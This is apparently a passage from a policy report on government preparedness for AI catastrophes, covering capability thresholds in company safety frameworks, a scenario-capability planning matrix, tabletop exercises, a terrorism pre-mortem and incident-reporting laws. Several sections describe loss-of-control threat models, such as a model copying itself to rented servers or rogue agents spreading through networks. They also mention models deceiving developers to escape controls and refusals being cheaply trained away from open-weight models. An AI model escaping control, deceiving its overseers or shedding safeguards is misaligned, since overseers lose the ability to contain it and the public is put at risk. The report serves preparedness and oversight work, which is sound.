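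The underwriters work separately from the writers because people who did not write a frightening story are freer to give it a probability near zero. Carpenter and colleagues also want scenarios to include a point where someone could have prevented the loss. In their example, a terrorist asks an AI system for a poison that is cheap to make, and security agencies that learn of the request can check the laboratories that hold the ingredients. Pricing the scenario with and without that check would give a government an estimate of what the check is worth.

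The comparison with terrorism insurance supports using underwriters to estimate losses, but not probabilities, which are harder to estimate for AI. The Atlanta request is only for an estimate of what the attack would cost. Insurers also know which buildings they cover, while nobody has a similar list of what an AI system outside human control could damage. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that their method improves on relying on history, but their main result assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. They accept that anxious underwriters could lead a regulator to ban something by mistake. Two scenarios that describe much the same event would also inflate the total, and adding more scenarios can't show how many catastrophes remain unimagined. The method is still a proposal, and Carpenter and colleagues think the best way to find out whether it is useful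 is to try it.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A *risk threshold* is a tolerated probability of a given harm, such as a 20% chance per year of a successful attack on the power grid. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, usually judged by tests, that triggers safety measures. A company can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. With 20 attempts a year, the risk stays below 20% as long as each attempt has less than about a 1.1% chance of success. Experts could estimate what test score corresponds to that chance, and the company could use that score as its capability threshold. But if cheap access to the model then doubled the number of attempts, a model with that same score would carry a 36% risk.

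Companies mostly use capability thresholds for practical reasons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a risk model covering every path to harm is extremely difficult to build. A company can test its own model, but it has little information about how many criminals will use it or how well their victims will defend themselves. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also favours mainly using capability thresholds, and recommends agreeing on them before testing to prevent arguments about them after the results are known.

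Murray and colleagues object that without estimating the risk, a company cannot say how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if companies judge a model by its marginal risk (the risk it adds to a baseline, such as the models already on sale), the total risk can grow unnoticed as the baseline shifts. If five releases in a row each add 10% to the existing risk, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by 61%.

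### Company frameworks: OpenAI and Anthropic

A company's safety framework names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and commits the company to stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. METR compared 12 of these policies in 2025. According to Anterola and colleagues, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says it expects to keep revising its thresholds, partly because society's defences change as AI improves.

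OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks when given only a goal. In early August 2026, after testing the unreleased GPT-6 Astra and consulting experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it designated the model Critical, the first to be placed at that level, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

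OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists monitoring, stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model among the measures. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

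Crossing the threshold changed how OpenAI handled and released Astra, but did not prevent its release. The definition of Critical does not specify a probability of harm, so a regulator cannot tell from the designation how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. Its earlier policy put a number on only one threshold, for AI research, without explaining how the company would measure it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That policy also listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but deferred setting a threshold for them. Anterola and colleagues report that the February 2026 revision dropped the cyber category, although Anthropic still tests for it. As of April, the policy had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but no longer specified which test results would show that a model had crossed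 them. Anthropic must instead make "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the danger.

In its April report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to be confident whether a model crosses the lower of these thresholds. Many models already gave the "significant help" described in the upper threshold, if that phrase is taken literally. Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the upper threshold, because the literal wording did not match the risk the company had in mind. It said it would probably revise the wording.

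A company that uses an argument rather than a fixed test to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold can consider evidence the test would miss. Fixed tests also quickly become too easy. But using an argument lets the company decide what counts as crossing the threshold after seeing the results. A numerical threshold alone would not solve this. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people plan biological attacks, Opus 4 raised scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just below a warning level of 2 set in advance. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the Opus 4.5 result may not differ meaningfully from 2.

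### How thresholds differ between developers

The table summarises the wording that Anterola and colleagues compared.

| Company | Cybersecurity | Biological weapons, lower level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical, both defined by what the model can do | Meaningful help for novices in making known threats |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
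| Anthropic | None since February 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons |

The companies largely agree on thresholds for biology, but not for cybersecurity. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified it as High, added safeguards and set up a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts in the institute's later evaluation, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to trigger. A company can take precautions that its policy doesn't require, but outsiders then can't know in advance what it will do.

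Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that any model able to complete the whole attack with a budget of 100 million tokens should trigger stronger safeguards. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the interval they chose, however, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. Ten failures in a row would not be very reassuring either, since the true success rate could still be as high as about 31%. A regulator would need many more than ten attempts per model.

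For AI research, they propose a threshold that is crossed when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend for three months or more. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October was only about twice the earlier pace, so a government that wants a warning while progress is still speeding up would need a lower threshold. No authority can yet enforce a shared minimum for either kind of threshold. California's AI safety law, SB-53, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for setting a weaker threshold than its competitors.

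## Working out what governments must be able to do

Company thresholds and state laws put duties on AI developers, but governments still have to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, compel a company to act if it refuses, and limit the damage if safeguards fail. No government can fund every response capability that might help, so officials need a way to choose which ones to build.

Most governments rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Planners can also look for capabilities that would be useful in many different futures, without first deciding which future is likely.

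### Ranking risks: the influenza plan

The British government ranks risks in its classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk has one responsible department, which assesses its impact and its likelihood over the next two to five years. The department also describes the worst plausible version of the event, called the "reasonable worst-case scenario", and planners prepare for it.

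This suits floods, which happen often enough for officials to check their estimates, but it worked badly for pandemics. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, and the preparations had not allowed for people spreading it without symptoms. A plan that relies on finding people who look ill can't do much against such a disease.

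The ranking was roughly right, since it put a pandemic first and one later occurred. The mistake was to prepare for only one kind of pandemic. The Cabinet Office now plans for all five routes by which diseases spread. It is also reviewing whether to use several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027.

An AI catastrophe may not get into the assessment. Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment leaves out emerging risks with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year, and those more than two years away (the Cabinet Office's own figure is two to five years). The likelihood limit should not exclude an AI catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and AI experts gave 0.35%. Spread evenly over eight years, those chances are about one in 80,000 and one in 2,300 a year, both above the limit.

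The time limit is harder to work around. The danger falls within it if AI progresses as fast as the AI Futures Project expects, but much of the danger falls far outside it if AGI arrives around 2050, the LEAP experts' median date. Officials would have to choose between these forecasts before they could decide whether to plan.

In practice the government treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up slowly. The Cabinet Office lists it among "longer term challenges", along with pressure on supply chains. The 2026 register covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so it would cover an attack on the power grid whether or not the attackers used AI. But it has no obvious place for a model that copied itself out of its developer's control.

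The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says that because officials cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold, the country also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services. This helps with a blackout whatever its cause, but stockpiles and emergency teams cannot stop an AI system that is still doing damage.

### Robust decision making

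In 2003, three RAND researchers, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, set out a method for such cases called *robust decision making*. Planners look for measures that do acceptably well in most futures, even if none is the best choice in the future that seems most likely. Defence planners in the US, bank supervisors and Dutch flood engineers have used methods of this kind.

Suppose the energy department wants to restore power within two days of an AI-enabled attack. Its staff list possible measures, such as training engineers to run the grid by hand or getting AI companies to agree to cut off attackers. They then create many scenarios by varying whatever they are unsure of, including the attackers' skill and the quality of freely downloadable models, and test every measure in each scenario.

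Suppose the agreement meets the two-day target in 55 of 100 futures, manual operation in 80, and the two together in 90. The staff then look for what the failures have in common. If the agreement mostly fails where downloadable models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, they know it depends on closed models staying well ahead. They can then change the measures and run the test again.

They also choose *signposts*, observable changes that would make them revise the plan. One signpost could be the lag between the best American models and their Chinese rivals. The department might decide in advance to spend more on manual operation if the lag fell below four months.

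The count of 55 successes in 100 futures depends on which futures the staff generated, so it is not a 55% chance of success. The staff could raise it by adding more futures with clumsy attackers. The results show in which futures a measure fails, which is useful to people who disagree about how likely those futures are. Somebody must still decide what counts as acceptable, and two days without electricity is more serious for a hospital than for a furniture shop.

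### A matrix of scenarios and capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues, a small team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, apply these ideas to AI crises and combine them with capability-based planning, in which officials use a set of scenarios to list what the state must be able to do. The US Department of Homeland Security drew up such a list in 2007 from 15 national scenarios. Twelve of them involved terrorism, so the list favoured capabilities useful against terrorism.

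The team chose its axes of variation before collecting scenarios, to avoid that kind of bias or at least make it visible. Each of the three axes has two values, giving eight combinations for each type of threat.

| Threat | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many actors have the AI capability | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun to improve itself |
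| Concentration of power | Outcome is intended or unintended | Actor is authorised or unauthorised | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised | Few or many actors |
| AI and cyberattack | Intended or unintended | Few or many actors | AI acts alone or a human approves |

The team looked for a published scenario to fit each combination. If several fitted, it chose the most severe, and it did not consider how likely a scenario was. Covering every combination would take 32 scenarios, but the library has 28 or 29, depending on which of the paper's counts is right.

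Each capability pairs a function with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" is a government's ability to cut off access to a model that customers are using. The team listed 65 such pairs, with targets that include computing power, models and infrastructure.

For each pair and scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates:

- *Applicable* (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
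- *Deployable* (D): could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- *Necessary* (N): would the response fail without it, because nothing else could replace it?

The rater then scores effectiveness (E) from 1, no noticeable difference, to 3, a change in the course of the crisis. Side effects (X) range from 1, where the only downside is the money and effort required, to 3, where the harm lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger from the crisis. Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

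The ratings depend heavily on timing. Raters break a scenario into stages and find the earliest one that meets three conditions: the need exists, a government acting in good faith would know and agree that it should act, and the action can reach its target. They judge effectiveness and side effects from that stage. For the deployable gate, they look at the last stage before delay makes the action less effective or more harmful, which gives the government as much time as possible to improvise.

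A government can then apply whichever decision rule fits its priorities. Each rule counts the scenarios in which a capability passes certain tests.

| Rule | Test | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | It helps, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | It helps and costs only money and effort |
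| Load-bearing | N, E ≥ 2 | It helps and has no substitute |
| Worst case | N, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | It helps and has no substitute in an existential crisis |

### The no-regret rule on a small example

The following matrix is invented. It has three capabilities and four scenarios, and "yes" marks the cells that pass the no-regret test.

| Capability | Gang uses AI to attack the grid | Terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen | Model copies itself to rented servers | Executives use AI to seize power | No-regret score |
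|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene a crisis team within hours | E 2, X 1: yes | E 2, X 1: yes | E 2, X 1: yes | E 1, X 1: no | 3 of 4 |
| Order a company to suspend a model | E 2, X 2: yes | E 1, X 2: no | Not applicable | E 3, X 2: yes | 2 of 4 |
| Switch off data centres | E 2, X 3: no | Not applicable | E 3, X 2: yes | E 2, X 3: no | 1 of 4 |

Suspending the model does little about the pathogen because the terrorist already has the design. It also would not stop the escaped model, which no longer runs on the company's service. Switching off data centres could stop the escaped model, but during an attack on the grid it would also shut down computers that hospitals and banks need.

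The crisis team ranks first under the no-regret rule but scores zero under the decisive-only rule, where the other two capabilities score one each. A government that wants something useful in most crises would start with the team, but it would start with the powers to shut things down if it most feared a crisis that coordination alone could not stop.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret capability as one that never backfires, but the formula does not count harm against a capability. The data-centre power is severely harmful in two of the four scenarios, yet it would get the same score, one out of four, if it were merely useless in those two. This may be acceptable, since a government can hold a power without using it. But officials would have to recognise which crisis they were in, and a gang's attack and an escaped model might look much the same in the first hours.

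The scores also depend on the mix of scenarios. If the planners added three more grid attacks with the same ratings, the score for the power to suspend a model would rise from 50% to 71% and the score for the data-centre power would fall from 25% to 14%, although neither power had changed. Leaving out probabilities gives every scenario in the library equal weight, as the team acknowledges.

The assumption that the government acts in good faith may not hold in the last scenario. If ministers were helping the executives, they would not order the company to suspend its model, and they might use the new power against its competitors. A country worried about AI-assisted coups would want to know whether each capability exists and who controls it.

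### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Its members assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two raters per capability. Mengesha and colleagues present the results as a demonstration and treat the specific ranking as tentative.

A competent government could improvise very few of the 13 capabilities. For each type of crisis, the team compared how often a capability was needed with how often it was both needed and possible to improvise. The difference was 62 percentage points for loss of control and 57 for concentration of power, but only 38 for biology and 36 for cyberattack. This pattern is plausible because health agencies and cyber defence centres already exist, whereas no ministry has experience of containing an AI system that resists shutdown, even if the percentages are little more than the raters' impressions.

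Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed model passed in 32%, the highest share. The team suggests that if a larger study produces the same ranking, a government could start with coordination before deciding how much risk to accept.

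The rules agree partly because of how the team built them. Four of the five use the same effectiveness threshold, E ≥ 2, and the exception, decisive-only, is the rule that changed the order. A government that doubts whether partly effective measures are worth having would therefore still have to choose between the rules, which the method seemed to make unnecessary.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary at once, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all of them would work only 28% of the time. This is in tension with the advice to begin with coordination, because a government that built the top few items on the no-regret list might improve its response to a cyberattack and still have no working response to an escaped model. Biological scenarios had far fewer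 necessary capabilities, so a government could improve its response to them one capability at a time.

Few capabilities were needed only in existential scenarios, and all of them were ways to contain computing power, models, deployments or infrastructure. One scenario, about winning a race to AGI, had no necessary capabilities. Either the list of capabilities is incomplete or such a race is not a problem that an emergency response can solve.

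The team also compared its library with the five worlds in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*. Every scenario could happen in at least two of them, which the team takes as a sign that the capabilities are useful even though the government doesn't know which world to expect. But only 14% of the scenarios fitted Slow Burn, the world in which AI progress slows, so an official who expects that world could reasonably say that most of the library doesn't apply.

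A complete study would need thousands of judgements. The team tried using language models as extra raters, but says researchers must first check these ratings against experts' ratings. Even a complete matrix would rank priorities but not set a budget, show what a particular country already has, or include triggers for when to invest. The American scenarios from the 2000s kept shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed, so the team wants governments to revisit the library at agreed signposts.

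### Plans for single threats

Other groups have examined particular threats or parts of the response. In 2024, Akash Wasil and co-authors assessed how well the US federal government could detect and respond to national security threats from AI. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a report on preparing for AI security incidents. The following month, RAND argued for planning a response to loss of control and outlined a plan. Mengesha and colleagues object that such work covers single threats or hand-picked scenarios, so it cannot show which capabilities would be useful in several crises.

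Because the matrix is broad, it also lacks the detail needed to handle a particular crisis. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud servers, the matrix can show that a government needs to contain computing power. But the official responding would need to know who would spot the copy, which agency is in charge, whom to consult, and which law allows the government to make a cloud provider switch off a customer. Answering those questions takes a detailed plan for that specific crisis. A government could sensibly use the matrix to decide which capabilities to build, then write detailed plans to find out whether those capabilities would work together.

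In March 2026 Chatham House, a British think tank, examined past crises. According to Mengesha and colleagues' summary, governments and companies built their networks for responding to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 during those crises, not before them. That history supports the two steps from the pilot that are easiest to carry out and don't depend on its scores: naming a lead institution now for each type of AI crisis, and checking that its staff know the right people in AI companies and allied governments.

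### Who owns the task in Britain

Britain gives each emergency a lead department. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero leads on a national power outage, from risk assessment to recovery, as a minister confirmed in a June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026). The Amber Book, the government's crisis management manual, gives the Cabinet Office the lead in crises that affect the whole country at once. A UK Government update on the COVID-19 inquiry adds that the Cabinet Office has written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for when it should take over.

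If an AI-enabled attack blacked out the country, the energy department would know its job, but it is less clear who would deal with the AI system. The AI Security Institute tests models, but the companies best placed to switch one off are mostly American. A committee report published by the UK Parliament found a wider problem, "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments are responsible for which parts of national security.

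The closest thing Britain has to capability-based planning is the National Capabilities Assessment, which the Cabinet Office led in 2026 with support from the Government Office for Science. Officials examined all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the findings. The Cabinet Office says the government is addressing the weaknesses identified, but the assessment is internal, so outsiders can't judge the results. The Cabinet Office has also piloted independent panels to scrutinise its plans for the most severe crises.

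Mengesha and colleagues call the assessment the only current route in Britain to preparing for sudden AI crises. However, officials test the capabilities against planning assumptions built on reasonable worst-case scenarios. If those scenarios don't include an escaped AI model, the government could do well on every capability and still be unable to contain one. No department has the job of working out which capabilities AI crises would require. Adding a few AI scenarios to the next assessment would be a modest change, and it would at least force officials to decide who is responsible for each scenario.

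### Who owns it in the United States

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, chairs the Force. It is to consult groups including AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027.

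At its first meeting, the Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". These subjects roughly match three of the four threats in the British pilot, but omit the fourth, concentration of power. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later, Clayton named incident reporting, and how government and industry respond to incidents, as a central priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

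The Force can bring senior officials together quickly, which the pilot suggests is useful in most crises. But a report due in four months cannot keep a capability ready for years, so much depends on which agencies become responsible for its recommendations. The Justice Department has already set up its own task force, announced on 5 November, as its main point of contact with the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a body that will coordinate investigations and prosecutions. Prosecutors can deter a gang from attacking the grid, but they can do little to restore power after an attack.

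The defence authorisation act of December 2025, passed before the Force existed, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the secretary of defence by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Its members are senior defence officials, and Lawfare describes their task as forecasting AI development, analysing threats, drafting policies to reduce the risks and planning for systems such as AGI. The British pilot attempted similar work. But a committee of defence officials is an unlikely place to decide how a civilian electricity company should respond, or when a regulator may order a commercial model offline.

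The federal government has gone beyond committees in dealing with software flaws. In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a system through which agencies, open-source developers and infrastructure companies receive vulnerability reports and coordinate repairs. It fulfils an order Trump gave in June and responds to officials' concern that criminals could use advanced AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, banks and energy networks, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The government set it up under existing legal powers. This is one case, but it fits the pilot's finding that states can more easily adapt what they already have to deal with cyberattacks than to deal with a loss of control.

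## Rehearsing, reporting and responding to incidents

Officials can test a plan before they need it by holding a tabletop exercise, in which the people who would carry out the plan talk through an invented crisis. These exercises are cheap because they don't require shutting down real systems such as power stations, but they can still reveal that two departments each expect the other to act.

### How a tabletop exercise works

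The organisers first set an objective and then assign roles. RAND wanted to learn from its "Day After" exercises on advanced AI what officials would need to know and be able to do in a crisis, and which plans they would wish they had written. Ten to 16 players usually act as the US president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. An exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation.

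*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In the opening turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The players read intelligence reports, question an expert and agree on advice for the president. The story then jumps forward a week. Investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories. The players decide again, and afterwards review their earlier choices. Some groups also work backwards from the disaster to what the government could have done beforehand. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts compare the notes from all the runs.

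The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. These responses conflict, since a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its cooperation. The players found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

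The players also did not know which machines the government could shut down selectively, or which infrastructure to unplug first. They wanted backup systems, a way to communicate if the telephone networks were compromised, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI. Two of the groups discussed what to ask of the public but could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

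Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior, while in another all 11 players came from government. Because the groups differed so much, gaps that appeared in every run, such as the inability to shut down selected systems, deserve more weight than those that only one group raised.

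### What other exercises found

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials per country played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for large numbers of cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model for anyone to download, with few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

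The officials had not agreed in advance when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating that instead of responding. They also could not test FlowGPT themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They wanted agreed thresholds for a national crisis, independent technical staff, and a review of how exposed their critical systems were. Some of them saw public funding and procurement as leverage, since a government can require information as a condition of funding or contracts.

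RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare games describes another scenario, run seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI and job losses before attacking AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign interference in time to respond, and state and local officials faced the trouble first without clear communication with federal agencies. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) list better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities proposed in an exercise on AI and biology.

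AI companies also hold exercises. OpenAI says its teams work through a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable. According to an Axios report republished as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Anthropic declined to comment. The planning focuses on educating members of Congress, because executives want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. This may help the companies survive politically, but it does little to keep essential services running.

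### What an exercise can't show

Exercises reveal gaps in a plan, but they don't show how likely an event is. The cyberattack in Robot Insurgency happened in all four runs because RAND wrote it into the scenario. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to 12 months, but running more exercises could not confirm that forecast.

The scenario also affects which gaps the players find. Smith and colleagues report that rapid attribution emerged as a central need, which is unsurprising because the game's designers had hidden the attacker's identity. The European players, who knew that criminals were misusing FlowGPT, argued about thresholds instead. A government that runs only one scenario may therefore spend its money on the problem that the scenario's author found most interesting.

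Repeating an exercise helps if the organisers change something between runs. RAND's Rich Girven said his team had run its nine scenarios 52 times by October 2025, and RAND's *“Day After” AGI Games* puts the total for its AGI centre in the hundreds. Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can attribute the attack quickly. A government would learn more from that than from another run of the original game, because if those players made no better choices than the earlier groups, faster attribution would look like a poor investment.

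### The pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people assume that a disaster has already happened and work out what caused it. This makes it easier to name weaknesses, because nobody has to argue first about whether the plan will fail.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, looks for mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could lead to such an attack. It defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds taken from laws on frontier AI. It ends with two fictional attacks and nine predictions about how the first real one will happen. Readers could check these predictions after the attack.

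Stephen Casper, one of its authors, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that he expects a cyber, biological or chemical attack, most likely through either a poorly protected closed model or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model controls all access to it and can combine several safeguards. Casper recommends leaving hazardous biological research out of the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests even when users disguise them, and monitoring both conversations and users. He accepts that this makes a model less useful for legitimate research.

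Open-weight models are much harder to protect. Casper says that someone can train away a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars at most, or pick from about 15,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that have already been altered this way. He estimates that open models are about six months behind closed ones, while the US institute estimated an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Based on his estimate, he expected an open model to match the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

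Well-known closed models also appear to be a concern. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. Carrying out an attack takes much more than a viable plan, but the safeguards Casper describes should have stopped these requests.

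Other researchers doubt that terrorists will choose such novel methods. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* points out that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and that a group risks embarrassment and wasted resources if a new weapon fails. The Homeland Security Newswire article draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, who said that AI had helped them use captured weapons, make bombs deadlier and study failed attacks. Breaking Defense (2026) describes how such gains could build on one another, as militants who master one captured weapon go on to seize more.

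If AI mainly makes ordinary attacks somewhat deadlier, many people could die without any single attack crossing the Belfer Center's threshold. This pattern and single attacks that cross the threshold could both occur, since hackers and militias face different obstacles. Casper's case is strongest for cyberattacks, where AI systems have already broken into real networks, and he concedes that biological and chemical terrorism is more uncertain.

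### Who must report an incident

Exercises and pre-mortems deal with imagined events. Governments can also learn from real incidents, including failures that did little damage, if someone reports them. Airlines and nuclear operators have long had to report accidents, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect a loss of control from public information, recommends similar duties for AI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have begun to introduce such duties.

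| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm; loss of control, or theft of a model's weights, that leads to physical harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
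| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Providers of those models | Serious incidents | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
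| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | Usually 15 days; ten for a death; two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In practice this also delays incident reports about those systems. The Omnibus did not postpone the separate reporting duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which matters more for catastrophic risk.

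### Deciding which incidents to escalate

A report is useful only if the rules cover the right incidents and somebody knows when to pass them on. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria that an official applies in sequence to decide whether an incident needs an international response.

An official assessing an incident first checks that AI helped to cause it and that no legal exclusion, such as one for military systems, applies. The official then immediately escalates three kinds of event, even if nobody has been hurt: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. For anything else, the official looks for incidents with the same root cause and assesses them together. The official also escalates if harm reaches level 4 on a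 five-level scale and is spreading across borders. The remaining criteria cover irreversible damage abroad and near misses. A near miss that reveals a weakness in other systems leads to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. The official discards the rest.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, including a China-linked spying campaign that used Claude Code, two led to alerts and three to no action. The exercise also exposed weaknesses in existing law. In most cases, SB 53 and the EU AI Act require a company to report only after harm has happened, but a developer may see its model help somebody with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring countries to report even a single case.

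Current AI laws also treat incidents one at a time. When thousands of users made sexualised deepfakes with the AI model Grok, at up to about 6,700 images an hour, no single image looked like a serious incident. EU rules already require banks to add together computer failures that share a cause. The same approach would cover a criminal campaign that used one AI model against hundreds of small companies.

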